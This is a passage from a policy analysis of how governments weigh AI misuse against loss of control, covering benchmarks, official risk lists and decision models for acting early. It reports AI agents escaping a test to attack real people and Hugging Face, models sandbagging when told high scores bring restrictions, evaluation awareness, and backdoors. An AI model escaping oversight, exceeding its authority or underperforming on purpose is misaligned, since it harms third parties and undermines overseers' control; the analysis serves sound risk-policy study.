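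Researchers can narrow this gap for misuse by making the test more realistic, as the laboratory trial did. For loss of control, a realistic test needs real opportunities, which can be dangerous to provide. In 2026 AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, which makes the tests safer but may make some less realistic.

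### What public benchmarks cover

If loss of control is harder to test, it might also attract fewer tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked this by matching 194,955 questions from six widely used public benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities named in the EU's code of practice. They used an AI model to do the matching, after comparing its judgement with that of human experts on 597 questions. They then grouped the results under the code's four main risks.

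| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted towards it | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 17 on knowledge of these threats |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading human oversight |

Loss of control comes last, with 0.4 per cent of the questions. None deal with self-replication or automated AI research. But the totals for the other risks are misleading, because nearly all the manipulation questions are about factual errors and social bias, and the same 1,353 questions about lawbreaking count towards both cyberattacks and the weapons category. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment, which Prandi and colleagues say mostly means knowledge of ethical theories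 from philosophy exams.

The sums in the paper's risk table are correct, although another table gives 824 misalignment questions instead of 813. The percentages are less reliable. More than half of the questions come from one benchmark, MMLU, which the paper lists at 115,700 questions. The MMLU test itself has about 14,000, so most of the rest are presumably practice questions distributed with it. Including them makes every other subject look rarer than it is.

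*Bench-2-CoP* therefore gives the detection mechanism little support. It shows that general benchmarks covered hacking and weapons almost as poorly as loss of control. The contrast between misuse and loss of control appears in specialised tests, such as cyber ranges and uplift trials, which Prandi and his co-authors left out because they wanted to know what companies commonly use as public evidence. A multiple-choice question would also be a poor way to find out whether a model evades oversight.

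### Harms with no single system to test

Slow social harms are hard to test for because their causes are spread over thousands of employers and millions of users, and their effects may take years to appear. For example, AI might gradually push young people out of office jobs, or people might lose the habit of making their own decisions. Neither harm depends on a model behaving differently during tests, and there may be no single model at fault.

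Ideally, researchers would compare a society that uses AI with an otherwise identical one that does not, but the closest they can get is comparing countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These countries also differ in wealth, schooling and the kinds of work people do, so AI would be only one of many possible explanations for a difference in employment.

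Evidence of these harms is slow to appear, but it usually does. Job losses eventually show up in labour statistics, even if economists argue about the cause. An early study that finds no harm therefore deserves little weight, as with loss of control, but here a government can expect to learn more by continuing to collect the figures.

### Misuse tests can mislead too

Critics of capability tests object that success in a laboratory does not necessarily lead to harm in the world. A would-be attacker also needs materials, money and patience, and has to avoid the police. Assuming intent makes testing easier, but it leaves out how many people want to carry out an attack. If very few do, a model that greatly increases their ability may still add little danger.

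In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. That is a serious increase, but it is much smaller than the fivefold uplift in the laboratory, and it rests on the forecasters' judgement. GovAI adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

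Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the simulated network in the cyber testing, and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model also had its safeguards off, unlike the version the public can use. The results are strong evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence that a customer could use it to break into a real company.

Testers can detect the capability for misuse more easily than loss of control, but they cannot easily measure how much misuse will follow. This may worsen the imbalance between the two risks, because a dramatic positive result can make misuse look more likely than it is, while an uninformative null result makes loss of control look less likely than it is. A test can also make misuse look less likely than it is, as the 2025 biology trial did for anyone who took it as reassurance about the models of 2026.

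### The missing ice in the IPCC's 2007 report

Climate science offers a test of whether this happens outside AI. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a new projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out future rapid changes in how the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets flow, because scientists could not yet model those changes well enough.

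The top of the range was lower than the 88 centimetres in the IPCC's 2001 report, although scientists had not become less worried about the ice. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the reports used different methods and dates, but a planner who looked only at the figures could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk. In 2013, when the IPCC included rapid changes in the ice, its likely range for the highest emissions reached 98 centimetres by 2100.

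This case supports part of the mechanism. The IPCC left a danger that scientists took seriously out of its most prominent number because they could not measure it in the approved way. But it stated the omission beside the range, only the upper end was affected, and sea-level rise remained one of the best-known risks of climate change. Scientists could also watch the ice from space while they improved their models, and the IPCC filled much of the gap within six years. They could not rely on observation in the same way with an AI system that behaves well whenever it detects an observer.

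By 2021 the IPCC had a better way to present what it could not model. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 and stated separately, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. An official report on AI could similarly state, next to each finding of "no evidence", how likely the test was to detect the danger if it existed.

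## Whether official lists of AI risks follow the strength of the evidence

If a demand for demonstrated evidence steers officials towards misuse that they can test, government lists of AI risks should feature hacking and weapons prominently and place loss of control low or omit it. One American document fits this description closely, but several others do not.

### The American mandate

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that the centre will, among other tasks, test AI systems for capabilities that may threaten national security, and that in these tests it "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among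 the examples.

The instruction still stood in late 2026, although the centre had changed its name again. An executive order of 29 September 2026 was called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and agencies began to write "SI" where they had written "AI", as NASA does in *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated). CAISI became CAISSI. On its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the sentence about demonstrable risks is the same apart from the new initials. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre.)

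The department did not rank the three examples or call the list complete. Loss of control's lower priority is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because anyone deciding what to test first would start with the risks the department named.

It is less clear that evidence explains the choice. The Commerce Department did not define "demonstrable", and other politicians have used the word for different risks. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, opposing California's SB 1047, called discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes the demonstrable risks and treated AI-assisted weapons as hypothetical. Ten months later the department put biological and chemical weapons in the demonstrable group. Some new evidence had appeared in between, including OpenAI's o3 outscoring most virologists on laboratory questions. But it mostly concerned biology, and Bengio and colleagues note that testers have paid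 less attention to chemical risks. The department's list also leaves out fraud with cloned voices, which already had victims.

The centre was also working on security before it was told to prefer demonstrable risks. Under its original name, it set up a taskforce with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

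The centre's recent output only partly matches its mandate. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several assessments of Chinese models, and in November 2026 the centre asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a draft about one of the standard ways to measure misuse. But a month earlier it had published guidance on systems that act without instructions, written with the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant action that nobody directed and breaks the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent. The guidance recommends that developers restrict the ways an agent could copy a model's weights, build a means of stopping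 the agent quickly, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

The guidance came out a few months after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, so the centre may have been responding to new evidence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May, with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report that covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse. NIST attributes that work to a federal directive, the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

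Published documents are also an imperfect guide to American priorities. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the government still had not released its framework for advanced models in October 2026. The US centre for AI safety had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

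The centre has reportedly stopped publishing findings on at least one subject that it could measure. Under the AI Action Plan, it was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which a tester can check by asking the models questions. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the centre no longer published this part of its findings (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If the reports are right, the centre stopped for some reason other than a lack of evidence.

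Congress could replace the mandate. A House bill would establish the centre by law and have it measure AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks" (House Science Committee, 2026). That task is not limited to demonstrable risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* supports such a law mainly because it would help protect the centre from political influence.

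### Eight risks in the 2026 international report

The *International AI Safety Report* covers a much wider range of risks than the American mandate. For each risk in the 2026 edition, the table below lists the main evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite, some of the words they use to describe the risk's status, and the number of pages they devote to it.

| Risk | Main evidence | Words for its status | Pages |
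|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | Incident databases, surveys, recorded frauds | "well-documented", but data on prevalence "limited" | 5 |
| Influence and manipulation | Experiments, the largest with almost 77,000 people | "documented but not yet widespread" | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | Companies' reports of misuse, hacking competitions, benchmarks | "strong evidence" that attackers use AI; effect on overall scale "uncertain" | 7 |
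| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of expert knowledge, a few uplift studies | "substantial uncertainty" | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | Recorded failures, benchmarks | "already caused real-world harm" | 5 |
| Loss of control | Laboratory demonstrations, theory, expert opinion | "hypothesised"; current systems "lack the capabilities" | 8 |
| Jobs | Employment data, studies of freelance work | "mixed" | 5 |
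| Human autonomy | Mostly small or short studies, company data on users | "early-stage and mixed" (on AI companions) | 7 |

The wording in the third column follows the evidence closely, as it should in a scientific summary, but the page counts do not. Loss of control has the weakest evidence and the longest section, while fake content and unreliable systems have two of the shortest despite plenty of recorded harm. Page count is a crude measure of attention, since some of these sections contain large tables and charts. But loss of control would hardly have eight pages if a high evidentiary threshold had caused it to be neglected.

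The order of the sections also seems to follow the evidence, but only within each of the report's three categories. Fake content comes before weapons, unreliable systems before loss of control, and jobs before autonomy. Across categories the pattern fails, because biological weapons come before unreliable systems, which have done far more recorded harm. The 2025 edition used much the same order, so the order may simply be left over from it. Chapter order is therefore only weak evidence of how the report ranks the risks.

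The section on jobs shows that "strong evidence" can mean good data about a risk or evidence that the harm is large. Researchers have better data on employment than on most AI risks. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This evidence is fairly good, but it does not yet point to large harm. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, but an official might still worry more about them.

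The strength of the evidence can vary even within a single risk, such as cyberattacks. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. This is good evidence that attackers use AI, but it does little to show whether AI has made attacks more common overall. Bengio and colleagues warn that part of any recorded increase could come from better detection.

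### Two burdens of proof

The 2026 edition puts the burden of proof on opposite sides when it describes biological weapons and loss of control. Developers acted on biological weapons because they could not rule out a danger, whereas Bengio and colleagues state in the executive summary that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" of loss of control.

With weapons, for example, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though it had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level of biological or chemical ability at which Anthropic's policy requires them. It did so because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached that level. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, calling this a "precautionary approach". Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off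 an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 without the extra safeguards if the burden had been to prove danger, since nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. If the writers had asked whether anyone could rule out loss of control, they would have needed to say how likely the tests were to reveal the capabilities that models seemed to lack. Their own account gives reasons to doubt that the tests would reveal them, because models increasingly recognise tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

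The contrast arises partly because the developers were deciding whether to add safeguards, while the scientists were describing the evidence. The scientists are also cautious in their section on biological weapons, where they write that material barriers may still stop a novice. They never propose a lower standard of proof for weapons than for loss of control.

Good evidence also supported the statement about capabilities. At the time, AI agents lost track of long tasks, often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. A model might hide an ability in a test, but it is much less plausible that models were hiding the ability to do long, complicated jobs from companies trying hard to sell it. The statement therefore did not depend only on a null result from a test of good behaviour.

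Such a statement goes out of date quickly. The February wording was based on evidence published before December 2025, and the attempts to evade human oversight it described came mainly from laboratory experiments. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models had attacked a real company without being instructed to. That falls well short of losing control with no clear way to regain it, but an official who still relies on the February wording should at least ask whether it describes the latest models.

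The risks were also treated differently because developers had set thresholds for weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each described a level of chemical and biological capability that would call for more protection, so they could ask whether a model might have reached it. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to say when a model would be likely enough to undermine human control to justify compulsory safeguards. Without an agreed threshold, a developer cannot easily say that it is unable to rule out that a model has crossed it. Anyone who wants to apply the weapons standard to loss of control would first have to propose a threshold.

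### What the 2026 edition left out

The choice of risks is harder to reconcile with a bias towards demonstrated evidence. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped four sections, on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. All four subjects are better documented than AI-assisted biological attacks, of which they describe no actual case. The section they added, on human autonomy, relies on early and conflicting studies. In one, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at spotting tumours unaided after several months of using AI support. That decline is worrying, but it is a narrow basis for a general claim about human autonomy.

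The writers chose risks that were especially uncertain, so strong evidence made a risk less suitable for the report. This is almost the opposite of the selection rule that the bias claim predicts.

The narrower scope gave misuse a larger share of the risk sections, up from four of 13 in 2025 (31 per cent) to four of eight in 2026 (50 per cent). The share for loss of control also rose, from one section in 13 to one in eight. The share fell most for everyday harms to people who had not been the target of any attack, such as unfair treatment by a biased system.

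Because of the narrower scope, a government that reads only the 2026 edition could underestimate some well-documented harms. People worried about loss of control have the opposite concern, that governments will underestimate risks that are not yet well documented.

### Control risks on official lists

Governments put problems with controlling AI on their agenda before any harm from them had been recorded. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to in November 2023, named "unintended issues of control" alongside deliberate misuse. The governments explained that they did not fully understand the capabilities of advanced AI and so found them hard to predict. Treating this lack of knowledge as a reason for concern is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle.

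The Declaration also recognised better-documented harms, as Bengio and colleagues note, including the effects of AI on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. But the governments singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They presented these as fields where both misuse and control problems might arise, though an official could read the choice as ranking the two fields above everything else.

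The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives control a firmer place. It names four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Loss of control is second on the code's list of risks, ahead of cyberattacks, although the code does not present the order as a ranking. Signatories have to assess each listed risk and decide whether it is acceptable, even if no model has ever caused the harm. The AI Act allows this by defining systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones. Signatories also have to look for other large-scale risks, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify. California's SB 53 also lists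 loss of control alongside hacking and biological attack.

These lists are not independent. The introductory text of the AI Act refers to risks that "international approaches" had identified, and its phrase about control is almost the same as Bletchley's. Once a risk is on a prominent list, later officials may copy it without weighing the evidence again. So the European list is good evidence that officials do not require demonstrated harm, but it should not count as a separate judgement that loss of control deserves attention.

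A weaker version of the bias claim could still be true. Officials might list loss of control as a risk but spend most of their money on hacking and weapons, where testers can produce results. Budgets and staff numbers for each risk would be better evidence than any list, but these documents do not give them.

### Britain's change of name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, nearly four months before the American change. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would work on problems such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

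This looks like a move towards misuse, since every example on the list involves a criminal or an enemy and none involves loss of control. It is difficult to explain as a move towards stronger evidence. Biased outputs are not on the list, although researchers had documented them well and Bengio had included them among the established harms only the month before. Of the examples that are listed, fraud and child abuse imagery had good evidence behind them, but biological weapons did not.

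The institute's research did not narrow as much as the announcement suggests. In 2025 it published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to new computers, an ability closely tied to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report its results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but less consistently on others. The official examples therefore reflect how ministers wanted to present the institute more than the full range of its staff's research.

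### Three explanations compared

At least three things could explain which risks appear on these lists. If officials go by the strength of the evidence, fraud, fake sexual images and biased outputs should come first, biological weapons lower, and loss of control last until an incident occurs. If they go by severity, biological weapons and loss of control should lead, however thin the evidence. If they go by the remit of security agencies, the lists should favour weapons, hacking, crime and foreign interference, because some officials already have the job of stopping the people responsible. Bias and copyright would then be missing, and loss of control would appear only when it resembled a security breach.

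Bias and loss of control are more useful than hacking or biological weapons for choosing among these explanations, because the explanations make different predictions about them. Hacking doesn't help because all three can account for its listing. It is well documented, potentially severe and something security agencies normally deal with. Biological weapons don't help in choosing between severity and remit, because both predict that they will be listed.

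| Document | Strength of evidence | Severity | Security remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Fails: names control risks | Fits | Partly: stresses cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also names control |
| British institute's new focus, 2025 | Fails: sets bias aside | Partly: includes weapons, but also fraud | Fits |
| American mandate, 2025 and 2026 | Partly: asks for "demonstrable" risks, but omits fraud | Partly: omits loss of control | Fits |
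| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Fails: lists loss of control | Fits | Partly: goes beyond attacks by people |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026, choice of risks | Fails: drops bias and privacy | Partly: keeps jobs and unreliable systems | Fails: same reason |
| Same edition, words for status | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| American guidance on control incidents, 2026 | Partly: follows real incidents, but the work began earlier | Partly: covers minor incidents too | Fits |

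These verdicts are inferences from the texts. The international report explains how its risks were chosen, but the Commerce Department did not explain its choices, and a list can match an explanation even if it was drawn up for other reasons. The verdicts also rest on only a few documents, some of which borrow from others.

Even so, the strength of the evidence is the weakest explanation for which risks officials choose, though it accounts well for how scientists describe each risk. Severity best explains the two lists that many governments agreed on together. The security remit best explains the choices of the British and American institutes, which is unsurprising because their governments had just given them security responsibilities.

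A supporter of the bias claim could reply that the American mandate still favours risks that testers can demonstrate. Biological weapons and loss of control are both severe, and the department named the one that is easier to test. But a biological attack also has a human attacker, while loss of control may not, so the comparison cannot show whether the department preferred testable risks or risks with an enemy behind them.

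Another task in the same mandate does separate them. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to examine foreign AI systems for security problems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden trigger for a particular behavior, and testers may find it as hard to detect as a harmful tendency that arose by accident. The evidence for the danger is also thin. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models, but that nobody has established whether this kind of tampering is feasible in practice. The department still asked for the search on the basis of a mere possibility, but it did not ask for a similar search for accidental tendencies in American models.

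Bias is the reverse case, since testers can measure it fairly easily, there is usually no adversary behind it, and the British government told its institute not to focus on it. Together, the two cases suggest that an adversary mattered more than evidence to these two institutes. But two cases are not many, and the American centre's reported silence about Chinese propaganda fits neither pattern, because that risk is testable and has a foreign rival behind it.

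On that reading, better tests alone might not have moved loss of control up the American list. It may have helped that AI agents began to behave like intruders. In the October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent that exceeds its instructions as the source of an incident and build their advice on existing cybersecurity practice. Their definition covers unauthorised payments and physical actions as well as hacking. The definition would be much less useful for a gradual loss of control in which every system did what its operator had asked.

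## How to compare the cost of acting too early with the cost of waiting

Loss of control appears on one official list and not on another. Whatever the reason, a government still has to decide whether to make a rule about it now or wait for better evidence. People usually argue about this with words like "premature" and "too late", which make it hard to tell where they disagree, but a short calculation makes that clearer.

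### A threshold for acting now

The calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the risk is real
- L, the loss if the risk is real and nobody does anything
- C, the cost of the rule
- e, the share of the loss that the rule prevents
- q, the chance that, if the risk is real, convincing evidence comes too late for a rule to help

A government that acts now bears the cost of the rule, C, whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, which has probability p, the government also suffers the share of the loss L that the rule cannot prevent, 1 − e. Its expected cost is therefore C + p(1 − e)L.

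A government that waits incurs no cost if the risk is not real. If the risk is real, which has probability p, the evidence comes too late with probability q and the government suffers the whole loss, L. Otherwise it adopts the rule in time at a cost of C, and the rule prevents a share e of the loss, leaving (1 − e)L. The expected cost of waiting is p[qL + (1 − q)(C + (1 − e)L)].

Acting now is better when the first expected cost is lower than the second. After some cancelling, that happens when

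p > C ÷ (q·e·L + (1 − q)·C)

The denominator is what an early rule would have saved if the risk turns out to be real. With probability q, waiting would have meant acting too late, and the early rule would have saved the protection lost by the delay, worth e·L. With probability 1 − q, the government pays for the rule anyway, so acting early would have cost nothing extra.

Suppose the rule costs 1, the loss is 100 and the rule prevents half of it.

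| Chance that evidence comes too late (q) | Act now if the chance that the risk is real (p) is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (never) |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 2% |

An early rule is never worth adopting if evidence always comes in time, because waiting then does no harm. If evidence never comes in time, the rule is worth adopting when the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of the rule divided by the size of the loss it would prevent.

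Two officials can therefore agree on how likely the danger is and still disagree about the rule. Suppose both put p, the chance that the risk is real, at 10 per cent. Acting now then has an expected cost of 6. The official who puts q at 0.05 expects waiting to cost about 5.3, so she waits. Her colleague puts q at 0.3, expects waiting to cost about 6.6, and acts. New research on p would not make them agree unless it moved p below 6.4 per cent or above 29 per cent. They would do better to argue about q, which nobody has measured for loss of control.

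### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that a government that waits never sees a false alarm. Suppose that a harmless risk produces convincing but false evidence with probability f, and that the government then adopts the rule unnecessarily. The threshold becomes (1 − f)C ÷ (q·e·L + (1 − q − f)·C). If f is 0.2, the 29 per cent threshold falls to 25 per cent and the 6.4 per cent threshold to 5.2 per cent. False alarms favour acting sooner because the purpose of waiting is to avoid unnecessary rules, and the more likely a government is to be misled later, the less it saves by waiting.

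Whether the government can repeal the rule matters more. The formula counts the full cost of an early rule even if the danger turns out not to exist. If the government could repeal the rule in that case and save half the cost, the two thresholds would fall to 17 and 3.3 per cent. If nobody could repeal it, and it ended up costing three times as much as a later, better-informed rule, they would rise to 87 and 19 per cent. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* raises this concern about "entrenching" bad interventions, and on these numbers it is serious.

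A rule can also produce information. Suppose a reporting law prevents no harm itself but lowers q from 0.3 to 0.05. The law is worth up to p × 0.25 × (e·L − C). If p is 5 per cent, the government should be willing to pay up to about 60 per cent of the full rule's cost for it. Even if p is only 1 per cent, too low to justify the full rule at any value of q, the reporting law is worth about 12 per cent of that cost.

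This is a good argument for rules that produce evidence, but its strength depends on how much the rules lower q. California's SB 53 did not require the best-known incident of its first year to be reported. A law that lowered q by only 0.01 would be worth about 0.02 when p is 5 per cent.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year.

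Suppose that a dam in a wild valley would be worth 10. Left alone, the valley will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, and researchers will know which in a year. The valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who has to decide now builds the dam. A planner who can wait builds it only if the valley turns out to be worth nothing, and so gets either 10 or 18, an average of 14. Waiting therefore gains 4 on average, minus the benefits lost during a year without the dam. The OECD calls this gain quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

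Both sides of the AI debate can use the option-value argument. Someone who fears AI can see releasing a powerful model as the irreversible step, while someone who fears regulation can say the same of passing a law. The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too. For example, a company that buys pollution-control equipment can't quickly get its money back if the pollution turns out to do little damage. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, whereas a legislature can repeal a law, though often slowly.

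Waiting also has to leave the government able to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, similarly cautions that waiting is a real option only for someone with a credible right to act later. In the formula, q is the chance that the government has lost this option by the time it wants to use it.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting better science does not always justify more caution in the meantime. The paper compares two societies that consume the same possibly toxic substance and face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. That society has a reason to cut back less now, because it can adjust once it knows more ("learn then act"). It also has a reason to cut back more, because its later exposure will depend on what it learns, and it may want to protect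 itself against that uncertainty ("act then learn").

The second reason outweighs the first only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain. In one standard family of preferences, the condition holds only for people with a relative risk aversion below 1. (At exactly 1, doubling a small income is worth as much as doubling a large one.) For people more averse to risk than that, the prospect of better science is a reason to do less now. They may still have good reasons to take precautions, but the expectation of learning more is not one of them. In a later work, *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich name irreversibility and dislike of unknown probabilities as two more effects that can support early precaution, and warn that governments can misuse the principle for protectionism.

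### Two models of AI that give opposite advice

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied these ideas to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming, so the best plan is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up later.

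Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using AI then cannot stop using it. By their formula, the chance of disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

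In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, faster progress calls for slower adoption because more capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little of a very large future gain. If the potential damage is small, faster progress calls for faster adoption instead. They also propose a "regulatory sandbox", which would keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked low enough and let other sectors use it freely.

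The dates should not be taken literally, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. A more serious problem is that they treat the absence of bad news as evidence of safety. If AI systems become dangerous only once they are capable enough to escape oversight, 20 uneventful years with weaker systems are poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe, and the planner would become confident too soon.

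In their model, the planner also learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about the wilderness. Joshua Gans (2024) drops this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, using AI may be the only way society can find out that it is harmful, and wider use makes the harm more likely to show.

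Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and that the planner counts the second period at 90 per cent of the first. Without any learning, the planner should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If use reveals the harm, and the planner can then stop, full use is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent. The first period works as an experiment, and its possible cost is limited because the planner can end it. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in this threshold where its own payoffs require a plus. The 39 per cent here follows the payoffs.)

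If nobody can reverse the use of AI, a planner who would otherwise have adopted it should slow down, while one who would have rejected it may still want to try it a little to learn. If laboratories can discover the harm without public use, the chance to learn is never a reason to speed up adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay and Gans often recommends speed, largely because they disagree about where the evidence comes from and whether society can stop. Gans focuses mainly on lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he says have precedents. His argument works well for these risks because a government can watch them develop and respond. With loss of control, however, the experiment that reveals the danger might also cause the disaster. Gans has since written, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), that small experiments are better than a pause while it is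 still possible to limit the damage. That advice could also apply to AI agents, provided the experiments stay small.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The paper proves that this policy gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much more the company gains from the technology than society does. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

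Their guarantee covers only what the regulator doesn't know about the company. The regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous and a way to measure how far the company has scaled it. Such measurement has already proved difficult with limits on training computation.

### What a standard of proof assumes

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot say when evidence is strong enough without deciding which mistakes matter. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so somebody has to decide how much is sufficient, and that depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If Rudner is right, a government cannot avoid weighing the costs of acting too early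 against those of waiting by asking scientists to report when the evidence is strong enough.

Scientists could report a probability and let politicians decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, so scientists must still judge whether the evidence is strong enough. His answer is clever but not very practical, because a scientist who reports a range of probabilities still leaves politicians far more of the decision than one who announces that a risk is "established".

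Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which is that researchers make many of these judgements long before politicians see a result. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after that review.

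A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer protects the public but risks unnecessary regulation. Counting none of them reduces that risk but may leave people exposed to a carcinogen. There is no neutral way to classify a doubtful slide. The study also had only 50 rats at each dose, so it would have missed a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Larger studies reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

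An evaluator deciding whether an ambiguous conversation shows an AI model deceiving its user faces much the same choice. Douglas thinks values bear on how much evidence is enough and how to treat doubtful cases, but should not count as evidence for or against a hypothesis. An evaluator who dislikes regulation, for example, should not pretend that a clear case of deception is innocent.

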